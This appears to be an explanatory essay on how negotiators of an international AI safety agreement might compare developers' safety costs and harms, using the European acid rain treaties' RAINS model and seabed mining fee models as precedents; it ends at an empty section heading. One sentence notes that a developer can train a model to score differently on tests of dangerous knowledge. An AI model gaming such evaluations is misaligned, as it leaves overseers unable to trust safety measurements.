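# Comparing AI Developers' Safety Costs and Compute-Related Harms for International Agreements

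## What negotiators would compare, and why

Frontier developers are the companies and state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would hold all of them to common safety rules, such as testing before release, protecting models against theft, or limiting the pace of development. Such an agreement would cost some parties much more than others, and the harms it would reduce are hard to measure. Comparing safety costs and harms means estimating both on a basis that every party accepts, so that the parties can argue about who does what and who pays. Negotiators have tried this for acid rain and seabed mining, but nobody appears to have built an AI agreement around it.

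Suppose a rule requires two developers to run a set of tests before each release and secure the finished model to a given standard. The first developer already does most of this and loses a week. The second loses three months because it has to hire a security team, rebuild part of a data centre and wait for outside testers. The second developer asks for a lighter rule or for compensation, but its rival suspects that the three months are exaggerated. Understandably, neither will open its accounts, because they would reveal what each company is building and how fast.

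### The terms

*Safety cost* is everything a developer gives up to meet a safety requirement: money, staff, compute, model performance and time. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they perform. The slower developer pays for outside testers and equipment, moves engineers from product work to security, and runs tests on chips that could have served customers. Its model now refuses some harmless requests along with the harmful ones, and the developer releases it three months late. Researchers also use a narrower term, *safety tax* or alignment tax, for the performance, compute or time lost compared with an otherwise equal model without the safety measure, which leaves out money and staff.

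Some of these losses don't appear as spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's compute among customers, *capability research* (work meant to make models more capable) and *safety research* (work meant to make them less likely to cause harm, though some of it also advances capability). Its reference case assumes that customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. To double the safety share, a developer has to take five percentage points from customers or from capability research, and it loses whatever that compute would have done there.

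A *cost function* is a rule that gives the cost of reaching each level of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works with one that is simple enough to follow by hand. A firm that builds on a language model has a cost per unit of output of

c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of data in the model's safety training, a is the firm's cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents at n = 1, and β measures how easily the model learns. Set β at one half, purely for illustration. Halving the accident term then takes four times the data, and halving it again takes sixteen times. Since Tsoy assumes that the bill for data and training grows in proportion to the data, the bill quadruples at each step as well. So the *marginal cost*, the cost of one further unit of safety, keeps rising. The formula covers errors like toxic output or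 unqualified advice; Tsoy excludes catastrophes. It also assumes that more safety data never makes the model less useful, which removes model performance from the cost.

Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, has described something similar without giving figures. It reported that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards (mainly against help with chemical and biological weapons) in place alone and "at reasonable costs". It warned that higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and cited the research organisation RAND's judgment that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". A single company's cost function may therefore have no finite value at the highest safeguard levels.

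The *baseline* is what a party would have done without the agreement, and the *incremental cost* is the cost of complying minus the baseline cost. Suppose the rule in the example takes fourteen weeks of work. The first developer would have done thirteen of them anyway, so its incremental cost is one week. The other would have done only one, so its incremental cost is thirteen weeks. Both end up doing the same amount of safety work, and their incremental costs differ only because of what each would have done otherwise, which no outsider can observe. Compensating developers for incremental cost is also awkward because it pays more to those that had planned to do less safety work.

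An *impact model* estimates how much harm an activity causes and to whom, such as the extra illness downwind that results from a data centre's electricity use. *Expected harm* is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it would do, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that does a billion dollars of damage is an expected harm of a million dollars. A *side payment* is money, technology or access that leaves a party no worse off for joining, such as guaranteed use of advanced chips for a state that accepts inspections. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, includes joint research and sharing AI's benefits among the inducements that researchers have suggested. It also covers restricting trade in AI products with states that lack certification, as a penalty.

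### Safety as a global public good

A public good is something that people cannot easily be shut out of and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is the standard example. Fish in the open ocean are not a public good because a caught fish is gone, and satellite networks are not because the owner can cut off anyone who does not pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations, applies the idea to AI. If one developer prevents a catastrophe, everybody is spared it, including its competitors, but that developer alone pays for the prevention. Each party therefore gains by doing less than it would want all of them to do, and together they do too little. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also concluded that AI safety "may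 be underfunded by default", and proposed a jointly funded international research project. Harm can also fall on people who were not involved, such as those depicted in non-consensual intimate imagery, an example given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Anthropic now promises less on its own than it once did. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's first safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company that merely wanted looser commitments would use the same argument, and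 Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. Still, the policy also contains commitments that apply only if competitors do the same, which is at least what one would expect from a party that takes the problem seriously.

The public-good account may explain less than half of the shortfall. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule on research compute chosen to maximise their joint payoff. They go faster when racing because each lab counts only its own share of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds, and because each wants to arrive first and win the commercial prize. If development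 at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25 percent, it closes 69 percent. These figures depend on which motive is removed first, and averaging over both orders lowers the contest's share to 65 and 44 percent.

These numbers describe a scenario. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half their compute into research. I would not rely on the sizes, but the mechanism matters to anyone collecting cost figures. Part of what a developer loses through delay is ground lost to rivals, and that part shrinks if the rivals wait too. A developer therefore loses more from a three-month delay if it slows down alone than if everybody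 does. Negotiators need the figure for everybody slowing down, but a developer's own experience mostly supplies the figure for slowing down alone. A common rule also does not remove the loss where delays are unequal. In the opening example, the slower developer still falls about twelve weeks further behind.

Developers may not be able to solve this problem among themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two profit-seeking firms continually choose their speed. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the type it studies keeps two level firms at a safe pace permanently. Cooperation gets easier if the firms count the losses to society as their own, which is roughly what a treaty would try to make them do. Governments face a similar problem. Gan (2026) writes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a country that holds back alone is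 exposed, while each party to a joint pause is tempted to advance in secret. Cooperation is easier on verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as areas where even competitors gain from working together.

Blomquist and colleagues describe three difficulties with their own framing. First, if everyone shares a duty, no one may act on it, even though a handful of companies and states create most of the risk. Second, safety work overlaps with capability work. They regard incident-response procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content as separable from capability work, but not technical alignment research, reliability improvements or methods for supervising advanced models, because this work also tends to make models better. This is a serious problem for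 a cost comparison, since a reliability project that also improves the product costs its developer less than the budget line suggests, and perhaps nothing. Third, the overlap leaves room for "safety-washing", the presentation of capability work as safety work. The paper leaves the development of metrics to detect it to future research.

Unequal development is the remaining difficulty. Poorer states may feel that countries that already have the technology are slowing their growth by imposing safety requirements. Climate negotiators answered a similar complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", and an AI agreement would probably need some equivalent. The form of help should depend on how contributions to safety combine, which Blomquist and colleagues describe using categories from the wider literature. Where unsafe development in any one place endangers everyone,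 money does the most good where safety is weakest. But one successful laboratory could supply the world with a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified).

### Cost, harm and who pays

Arguments about safety rules often confuse what a measure costs with what harm it prevents and who should pay for it. The slower developer's three months are evidence only of cost. They don't show whether the tests would catch a dangerous model, since a measure can be very expensive and still useless. They also don't determine who should bear the loss, which could fall on the developer's owners, its customers, its government or the other parties to the agreement. Perhaps the party that can reduce a harm at the lowest cost should do the work, but someone else can fund it.

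Of these, the harm prevented is the hardest to establish, even for the developer. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A treaty body working from summaries will struggle to settle a question that a company with full access to its own model cannot.

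The questions are separate but not fully independent. Gan's paper on compute allocation compares two sources of chips for extra safety work: customers and capability research. Either source gives the same direct increase in safety research. Taking the chips from capability research also slows the arrival of stronger models, which leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up but prolongs exposure to the models already in use. The choice of who gives up the chips therefore changes how much harm the measure prevents, so negotiators who leave that choice until last may have to revise their estimates.

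### Why negotiators look at compute

Unlike most of what goes into an AI model, chips are visible from outside, so an inspector can count them without reading anyone's code or accounts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few companies make it. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* explains that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which nobody can buy or run inconspicuously, and that a supplier can withhold them because they are physical goods.

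The count is still a poor measure of harm. The European Union's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI (since revoked) both set compute thresholds, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* describes such thresholds as a useful proxy for deciding which systems should face extra testing. The testing is still needed to find out whether a system is dangerous. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, train a stronger model or test a safeguard. Cloud providers can tell training from everyday use, but telling safety research from capability research is harder.

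The hazard equation in Gan's racing model makes the gap visible. The risk of catastrophe at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the models, Ḟ the speed at which it rises, and S the stock of safety knowledge. The function h gives the danger of having models of that capability in use, and k the danger of each further step up. Compute appears nowhere in the equation. It acts through capability, speed and safety research, and not in proportion: in the calibration, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace at a given capability. A year of safety research at the assumed rate, meanwhile, multiplies the later hazard by about 0.36. Two developers with the same number of chips and equally capable models, advancing at the same speed, could thus differ almost threefold in the danger they pose. The calibration is invented, but any model in which safety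 work does some good will have this feature.

### The case against comparing

Negotiators could instead apply the same rule to every party, which would need no baseline and no inspection of anyone's accounts, and would make breaches easier to spot. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, for example, commits its six signatories to common layers of controls and audits. If costs affected obligations, every party would have a reason to inflate them. The slower developer in the example would report four months instead of three and relabel some capability work as safety work. A bad number can be worse than none if it makes a bargain look like a calculation. Gan also offers some support for a simple rule. Of the rules tested in the allocation model, one fixes constant compute shares before anyone knows how safety research works, and it loses little unless safety work also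 advances capability. Given the overlap that Blomquist and colleagues describe, that exception may cover most safety research.

I find the worry about manipulation stronger than the appeal to simplicity. Equal rules burden parties unequally, and the parties notice. In its policy, Anthropic urges countries to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom, but also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. The acid rain negotiators also had to choose between uniform cuts and cuts based on cost. Even if the parties accept equal rules, somebody has to decide which one to adopt. In Gan's racing model, requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while the coordinated limit on research compute lowers it to 4.1 percent. Both rules treat the labs alike, and the calibration uses the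 same parameters for all three labs, so the model leaves out unequal costs between them. Choosing between the rules still requires estimating what each would prevent and what it would cost.

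## The acid rain treaties: one model of costs and damage for all parties

In 1985, European governments agreed that each party would cut its sulphur emissions by the same percentage. In 1994, they gave each country its own target, set with the help of a shared computer model of what the cuts would cost and what they would protect. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, had begun building this model, RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), in 1983.

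Acid rain forms when clouds absorb sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia from power stations, vehicles and farms. It kills fish, washes nutrients out of soil and eats away stone. Europe's prevailing south-westerly wind carries much of the pollution north-east, so a country that cleaned up its power stations paid for benefits that went partly to its neighbours. Hordijk and Amann, who had both led the work on the RAINS model, observe in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (2007) that governments could agree that a policy was worth its cost and still disagree about who should pay.

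### A flat 30 percent

Governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain adopted the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979, but it did not oblige them to cut emissions by any set amount. A study by the OECD, an organisation of industrialised countries, had already shown in the early 1970s that emissions in one European country affected the air and rain in others. A joint monitoring programme, EMEP, then estimated how much pollution each country sent to the others. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a history written by participants, reports that the early results showed that emissions had to fall but not by how much.

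Twenty-one states signed the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1985) at Helsinki. Each promised to cut its yearly sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. They chose the 30 percent figure without an integrated model, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*.

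A single percentage is easy to state and to check, but how much it requires of each country depends on the base year. Britain did not sign. Four days before the meeting, the environment minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that Britain aimed to cut emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels by the end of the 1990s, which he said would amount to 47 percent from the 1970 peak (Hansard, 1985). Those figures imply that British emissions had already fallen by about a quarter during the 1970s, a reduction that a 1980 baseline did not count.

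The parties met the target, but critics objected that it had little to do with where sulphur did damage. *Integrated assessment of European air pollution emission control strategies* (Schopp, Amann and colleagues, 1999) reports that in 1990 more than 90 percent of the ecosystems in Poland and the Czech Republic received more acid than they could tolerate, while most of Greece, Spain, Portugal and Ireland stayed within the limit. A flat cut requires as much from a country whose sulphur falls on resistant soil as from one whose sulphur falls on a sensitive forest.

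### How RAINS works

The calculation starts from each country's energy forecast. *Integrated Assessment Modelling* (1998), a report the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) prepared for later negotiations, describes a version that divided energy use into 22 fuels and six economic sectors. A country's sulphur emissions from coal are the amount of coal it expects to burn multiplied by the sulphur released per unit. The baseline is the emissions expected with the pollution controls the law already requires.

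RAINS then calculates a cost curve for each country, which shows how much it would have to spend to reach each level of emissions. In a new coal-fired power station boiler, injecting limestone removes 60 percent of the sulphur and requires an investment of 22,000 ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro) per megawatt of thermal capacity. Wet scrubbing, which washes the exhaust gas, removes 95 percent for 49,000 ECU, and a regenerative scrubber removes 98 percent for 119,000 ECU. The first 60 percentage points therefore cost about 370 ECU each, the next 35 about 770 each, and the last three more than 23,000 each. RAINS spreads such investments over the life of the equipment at 4 percent interest and adds running costs. It produces the curve by ranking all the measures open to a country by their cost per extra tonne removed.

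The third component is a table of how much of each country's emissions lands in each square of a grid covering Europe, with squares 150 kilometres on a side. EMEP supplied the table from models that follow parcels of air as they pick up pollution and deposit it on the ground. It averaged the results over eleven years because the weather differs from year to year. For sulphur, it is accurate enough to assume that a country that halves its emissions halves its contribution to every square.

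An ecosystem's *critical load* is the amount of acid it can receive each year without long-term damage. It depends mostly on soil chemistry, because soil formed from limestone neutralises acid and granitic soil does not. RAINS compares the acid that lands in a square with the critical loads there, but does not predict how many fish or trees will die. Negotiators therefore never had to put a price on a lake. They could measure costs in money and damage in units of acid, and use critical loads to connect the two.

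The last step is a search for the cheapest set of cuts that respects the limits. In simplified form, the problem for n countries is to minimise

C₁(r₁) + C₂(r₂) + … + Cₙ(rₙ)

subject, at every place j, to

t₁ⱼ(E₁ − r₁) + t₂ⱼ(E₂ − r₂) + … + tₙⱼ(Eₙ − rₙ) + bⱼ ≤ Lⱼ

Here rᵢ is the emissions cut that country i makes, Cᵢ(rᵢ) is the cost of that cut, Eᵢ is the country's baseline emissions, and tᵢⱼ is the share of its emissions that lands at place j. The term bⱼ is the acid that reaches place j from other sources, and Lⱼ is the limit there.

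In practice Lⱼ was often higher than the critical load, because some places could not reach their critical load with any known equipment. The 1994 negotiators instead used *gap closure*, which requires reducing the excess at every place by the same percentage. If a forest receives ten units of acid and tolerates four, its gap is six, and closing half the gap means reducing deposition to seven. Both the percentage and the decision to require equal relative improvement everywhere are political choices. Some governments might accept equal relative improvement as fair even though the resulting national cuts are unequal.

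### Why the cheapest cuts are unequal

Suppose two countries, A and B, must together cut sulphur emissions by 40 units, and ignore for now where the sulphur lands. Cutting r units costs A r² and costs B 3r². If each cuts 20, they pay 400 and 1,200, or 1,600 in total. The last unit costs A about 40 and B about 120, so they can save money by shifting some of the cuts from B to A. The total is lowest, at 1,200, when A cuts 30 and B cuts 10, because the marginal cost is then 60 in both countries.

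| | A cuts | B cuts | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 20 | 20 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Cheapest cuts | 30 | 10 | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| B claims costs of 7r² | 35 | 5 | 1,225 | 75 | 1,300 |

The cheaper plan saves a quarter of the money but more than doubles A's bill, so A will refuse it unless A gains something else, such as cleaner air or a side payment from B. In the last row, B exaggerates its costs as 7r². The search uses that figure and assigns B only five units, so B's true bill falls to 75, while A's bill rises because A has to make up the difference.

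Where emissions land can reverse the result. Suppose the aim is to reduce the acid reaching one forest by 20 units, and a quarter of A's emissions and three quarters of B's land there. Cuts of 30 and 10 reduce deposition by only 15 units. Cuts of 20 and 20 achieve the required reduction at the lowest cost, though it is a coincidence that they are equal. They are the cheapest combination because the cost of keeping one more unit out of the forest is then the same in both countries, at 160.

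### How governments checked the figures

IIASA took the price and performance of each technology from plants already in operation and used the same values throughout Europe, so a government could not simply claim that scrubbers were expensive in its country. Only local conditions varied, such as fuel, boiler size, hours of use and wages. National experts supplied much of this local information, and IIASA then gave the parties the list of measures and the cost data to review. Hordijk and Amann describe long sessions in which IIASA and individual governments went through the inputs.

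The review led IIASA to change some of the model's inputs. IIASA raised the efficiency of limestone injection from 50 to 60 percent because German plants were achieving the higher figure. It also corrected the assumed price of low-sulphur heavy fuel oil after the European oil companies' environmental body challenged it. IIASA could not use the energy forecast Italy submitted because it was inconsistent. Some disagreements remained after the review. Ukraine reported sulphur dioxide emissions of 2.8 million tonnes for 1990, while the RAINS estimate was 3.7 million, and a gap of that size matters when targets are percentages of a base year.

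Critical loads were harder to police because each country compiled its own and could oblige its neighbours to cut more by reporting very sensitive forests. Before the 1999 agreement, modellers noticed that a few grid squares dominated the results of some scenarios. The centre that collected critical loads asked 18 parties to recheck 24 such squares. Of the ten that had replied by the time of UNECE's report, nine confirmed their data and Slovakia corrected its own after studying the ecosystems at a resolution of 250 metres.

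Two squares in southern Norway could not meet the target in a scenario that required every place to close 95 percent of its gap. Even with the best equipment, they could reach only 92 percent. Requiring that maximum would have imposed very high costs on other countries, but dropping the squares would have ignored real damage. If their target fell below 72 percent, they would no longer affect the model's results. The task force overseeing the modelling supported a relaxed target between 72 and 92 percent. The model could calculate the cost of each option, but officials still had to decide how much Europe should spend to protect the two squares.

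### Why they trusted the model

Hordijk and Amann give most of the credit to IIASA's position. Scientific organisations in both East and West funded the institute, and researchers from many countries built the model, so no government could dismiss the results as the work of a rival. Officials could also run RAINS themselves after a few hours of training, so a ministry that disliked a proposal could test an alternative before the next meeting. Even the version that Alcamo, Amann and colleagues described in the 1980s in *Acidification in Europe* ran on a personal computer. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* reports about 900 copies held by governments, companies, universities and environmental groups in more than 50 countries.

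Most of this testimony comes from people who built the model or took part in the talks. Funding for the model was also less evenly spread than the founding story suggests. The Nordic Council of Ministers, the Netherlands and Switzerland paid for the 1998 scenarios, and acidified lakes in Scandinavia had put the issue on the agenda. Nothing in the UNECE report indicates that the funding biased the results. If the two or three most worried governments funded a similar model for AI, its builders would still have to expect accusations of bias.

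Patt, in *Analytic Frameworks and Politics*, is more sceptical. Critical loads replaced an earlier interest in cost-benefit analysis, which would have required putting a price on environmental damage, but critical loads involved many of the same uncertainties and political decisions. Patt argues that policy-makers temporarily saw them as more reliable and less dependent on values, and overlooked the difficulties because they wanted to act quickly. If so, part of the trust in critical loads rested on a misunderstanding. It helped the negotiators reach an agreement, but it would be unwise to plan on repeating it.

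### From the model's results to national targets

Before the negotiators turned to RAINS, they planned to follow the uniform 30 percent cut with a uniform 60 percent cut. IIASA's sample calculations showed that targeted cuts would give more protection for less money. Governments found this change hard to accept, because a uniform cut looks fair and unequal cuts can distort competition between national industries. In 1992 they asked IIASA to analyse several scenarios. In one, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load fell from 30 percent in 1990 to 7 percent. That scenario became the basis of the Oslo Protocol, which 33 governments signed in 1994.

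Hordijk and Amann say that the negotiators adopted the scenario with minor alterations, but they do not list the changes or name the countries that obtained them. As developers of the model, they have an obvious reason to call departures from it minor. The national figures had moved too far apart to have come from a uniform rule. By 1998 the plans for 2010 on file with UNECE, some of them taken from treaty obligations, had Germany cutting sulphur dioxide by 88 percent from 1990 and Britain by 74 percent, while Greece's emissions would rise by 13 percent.

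Some of the targets were also easy to meet. France's Oslo ceiling for 2010 was 737,000 tonnes, but by 1998 RAINS projected that existing law alone would bring French emissions down to 489,000 tonnes. The gap may reflect legislation passed after the ceiling was set more than a generous target, and it doesn't show that France negotiated a looser ceiling than the model's result. But it shows how quickly a baseline can go out of date, even in an industry whose power stations last for decades.

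The next agreement, UNECE's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1999), covered more pollutants. Governments adopted it at Gothenburg on 30 November 1999, and it entered into force in May 2005. It set national ceilings for 2010 on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds, which together cause acidification, excess nutrients in soil and water, and ground-level ozone. InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, summarises the principle as requiring the biggest cuts from parties whose emissions do the most harm and are relatively cheap to reduce. Before the model's search began, the European Community countries made a political request that their own reduction plans serve as the starting point wherever these were stricter than current law.

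The proportional table that worked for sulphur did not work for ozone, because ozone formation depends on sunlight and on the mix of two pollutants. IIASA instead fitted a simplified statistical model to the results of EMEP's more complex one. Schopp and colleagues report that the cheapest cuts for an individual country could differ by up to 40 percent depending on which year's weather the modellers assumed. IIASA later added greenhouse gases to RAINS and renamed it GAINS (Greenhouse Gas and Air Pollution Interactions and Synergies). According to IIASA, negotiators used GAINS for the 2012 revision of the Gothenburg Protocol.

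### How good the cost estimates were

Hordijk and Amann claim that the targeted approach saved several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts. Nobody made the equal cuts, so their cost has to be estimated, and any error in the cost curves carries over into the estimated saving. The claim that targeted cuts were cheaper is much more certain than the size of the saving, because it requires only large differences in marginal cost between countries, which clearly existed.

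The curves may have overstated costs, because RAINS made no allowance for technological progress or changes in the structure of the economy, both of which strict targets can encourage. If a country could meet its target by closing an old steelworks or using less electricity, the model still included the cost of buying scrubbers. UNECE also describes the ammonia costs as less certain than those for sulphur and nitrogen oxides, because few European countries had practical experience with many of the techniques.

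Publishing the inputs at least allowed others to test them. Sternhufvud and Grennfelt's *A comparison between the cost curves in the RAINS-model* set IIASA's curves against Sweden's national environmental goals. A British ministry funded *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*, in which Suutari, Amann and colleagues traced how uncertainty builds up from the economic forecasts to the final estimate of ecosystems at risk. Estimates of the ecosystems at risk varied. The 1992 work put 30 percent of ecosystems above their critical loads for sulphur in 1990. Schopp and colleagues later put the figure for the same year at 15 percent, even though they also counted nitrogen, which should raise it. Some of the difference may come from the area covered, since the later study included Russia's vast and mostly unaffected forests.

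The fall in emissions cannot show whether RAINS was accurate, because the treaties did not cause all of it. *A probe into the acid deposition mitigation path in China* reports that sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by more than 90 percent since 1980 in Europe and the United States. The United States made its cuts under domestic law, and part of the European fall came from the collapse of energy demand in the former Soviet bloc between 1990 and 1995.

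### Which parts have a counterpart in AI

Nobody has built a model like RAINS for an AI agreement, so the comparison with AI is an inference. The emissions inventory is the easiest part to match. Officials can estimate sulphur emissions from the fuel a power station burns, and they could estimate compute from the number of chips and the hours they run. However, a sulphur inventory is a much better guide to harm than a compute inventory, because a tonne of sulphur dioxide is the same substance whoever emits it.

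The cost curves could partly carry over to AI. Several developers buy similar security upgrades and outside testing, so an independent body could collect typical prices and adjust them for local conditions, as IIASA did. The overlap between safety and capability work also has a parallel in RAINS, which listed a few measures, such as better housekeeping in vehicle repainting, at negative cost because they saved more in materials than they cost. But AI safety costs would be harder to estimate. Scrubbers had run for years in many plants, observed by engineers with no stake in the treaty, while safeguards for frontier models are new and operated by only a handful of companies, which keep most of the details confidential.

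The technology also has to change slowly enough for the estimates to be useful. The 1998 calculations projected costs twelve years ahead from equipment that was mostly already on the market. As with Anthropic's long biological trial, stronger models could make an AI cost curve obsolete before the parties finish reviewing it. The parties could shorten the review and update the curves every few months, but each update would reopen the negotiations.

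For AI, the table of who harms whom has a counterpart only for local effects, such as air pollution from generating a data centre's electricity. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the victims could be anywhere, and no wind pattern links them to the developer. Everyone is exposed to every developer's risk of causing a global catastrophe, which might simplify the table, but such risks don't add up as sulphur does. If ten countries each halve their sulphur, the forest receives half as much, but if nine of ten developers secure their models perfectly and the tenth publishes a dangerous one, most of the protection may be lost. A search that trades one developer's effort against another's would then produce cheap but useless plans.

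The critical load is the part of the acid rain model that AI lacks most completely. It requires a measurable dose and a level of that dose that does no significant harm. Compute can be measured, but it is not the dose. The probability of a catastrophe is closer to what matters, but nobody can measure it, and no level of it is harmless in the way that a little acid on limestone is. Negotiators would have to choose an acceptable probability based on their values and on how much they trust the people estimating it.

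If critical loads were partly political and still worked, as Patt's account suggests, AI negotiators may need only a limit that everyone accepts, even if science cannot establish it. The Gothenburg talks offer some support for this. For the effect of ozone on health, the modellers used an index of exposure above 60 parts per billion, although UNECE conceded that no value of the index above zero corresponded to a known level of risk. But the comparison with AI is limited, because everyone agreed that less ozone was better, monitoring stations could measure it, and the threshold came from the World Health Organization's guidelines. A score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not yet have that standing, and a developer can train a model to score differently.

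The institution looks easier to replicate than the science. Governments could found and jointly fund a body with staff from rival countries, open its methods to all parties and let each of them run the model. This would take time, as the first international measurements came about a decade before work on RAINS began, and the Oslo Protocol came eleven years after. But Europe adopted the flat 30 percent cut while IIASA was still building RAINS, and the Helsinki Protocol already required every party to report its emissions each year and how it had calculated them.

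## Seabed mining: a cost model built by a third party

In the late 1970s, governments at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea had to set fees and profit shares for an industry that did not yet exist. Companies hoped to mine manganese nodules, lumps of ore on the deep ocean floor that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. The nodules lay outside any country's jurisdiction, so a new International Seabed Authority would license the mining and collect payments on behalf of everyone. It had to charge little enough that companies would still mine, but enough to keep a few of them from taking most of the wealth.

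The right level depended on the miners' costs, which the four industrial consortia kept secret. Even in the 1980s, Broadus and Hoagland (1984), writing in *Conflict Resolution*, had to promise confidentiality to the consortium officials they interviewed. The builders of RAINS could use the prices of scrubbers already running in power stations, but no seabed mine existed to take costs from. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under J. D. Nyhart, a professor of ocean engineering and management, instead estimated the cost of a mine from its engineering.

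### From water depth to rate of return

*Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling, 1978), a summary for companies and officials, explains how the computer model worked. The model split a project into exploration, mining, transport and processing, and each of these into equipment and running costs. If a user entered a deeper site, the model recalculated the pumping power, the pipe and the mining ship, and then their prices. If the port was more distant, it changed the number and size of the transport ships. It assigned every expense to a year, added the revenue expected from metal prices and output, and applied the chosen tax and borrowing rules.

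Its main output was the *internal rate of return*, the yearly return that the project earns on the money tied up in it. This is the rate r at which

CF₀ + CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + CFₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ = 0

where CFₜ is the money received minus the money paid out in year t. Late income counts for less than early income, so the timing of a fee matters as well as its size.

The baseline mine would lift three million tons of nodules a year from 18,000 feet of water, 1,750 nautical miles from port. Its owners would spend about $560 million before selling anything. After that they would spend about $100 million a year and take in $258 million, two thirds of it from nickel. The calculated return was 18.14 percent. Nyhart's group then ran the model over 100 more times with different assumptions.

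| Change from the baseline | Rate of return (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1 |
| Revenue 25 percent lower | 9.5 |
| Revenue 25 percent higher | 24.5 |
| Nickel price 25 percent lower | 12.8 |
| Operating costs 25 percent higher | 15.1 |
| Capital costs 25 percent higher | 15.0 |
| Two-year delay before investing | 17.0 |
| Two-year delay between investing and mining | 13.0 |

Metal prices and ore quality, which the miners could not control, mattered more than the engineering costs that the group had worked hard to estimate. A delay after the equipment was in place hurt the project more than a 25 percent overrun in the cost of building it.

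Other estimates suggest how far off the baseline could have been. *Deep Ocean Mining* (1978), by the US General Accounting Office, projected that the consortia would invest $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion before reaching commercial operation. Divided equally among four consortia, that is $525 million to $775 million each, which is consistent with MIT's figure. But *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (Flipse, 1982) estimated an investment of almost $1.5 billion for a mine of the same capacity, and a return of about 7 percent. Inflation explains only part of that gap. In tests by Texas A&M Sea Grant (1985), the return fell by 14 percentage points, to 11 percent, if metal prices rose half as fast as costs. So a competent outsider could have given the negotiators a much more pessimistic estimate, which would have made the same fee look ruinous.

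### Testing a fee

A delegate could enter a proposal in the model and see what return it left the miner. A charge on revenue affects a mine in the same way as a fall in metal prices, so the results above give a rough idea of what such a charge would do. By interpolation, a charge of 5 percent lowers the return by about one and a half percentage points, to about 16.6 percent. A charge of 25 percent lowers it to 9.5 percent, which is not much for a venture this uncertain.

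The form of the charge also matters. At the baseline figures, a charge of 5 percent of revenue and a charge of 8.2 percent of operating profit (revenue minus operating costs) would each bring the Authority $12.9 million a year. If prices change, the two charges raise different amounts.

| Revenue | Authority receives 5 percent of revenue | Authority receives 8.2 percent of operating profit |
|---|---|---|
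| 25 percent below forecast | $9.7 million | $7.6 million |
| As forecast | $12.9 million | $12.9 million |
| 25 percent above forecast | $16.1 million | $18.2 million |

A miner that fears low prices prefers the profit share, because it pays less when prices are low. A government that expects high prices also prefers it, because it expects to receive more. Their different views of future prices allow them to agree on the scheme. Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, lists dovetailing such differences as one way a model can help negotiators. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that his later work on the seabed terms considers the parties' different judgments of probability and attitudes to risk.

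In August 1979, Sebenius and Lance Antrim, one of the model's builders, wrote an informal analysis of a Norwegian proposal on the fees. The convention eventually let a miner choose between a charge on production alone and a smaller production charge combined with a share of profits that rose with the miner's return on investment.

### Why rivals accepted it

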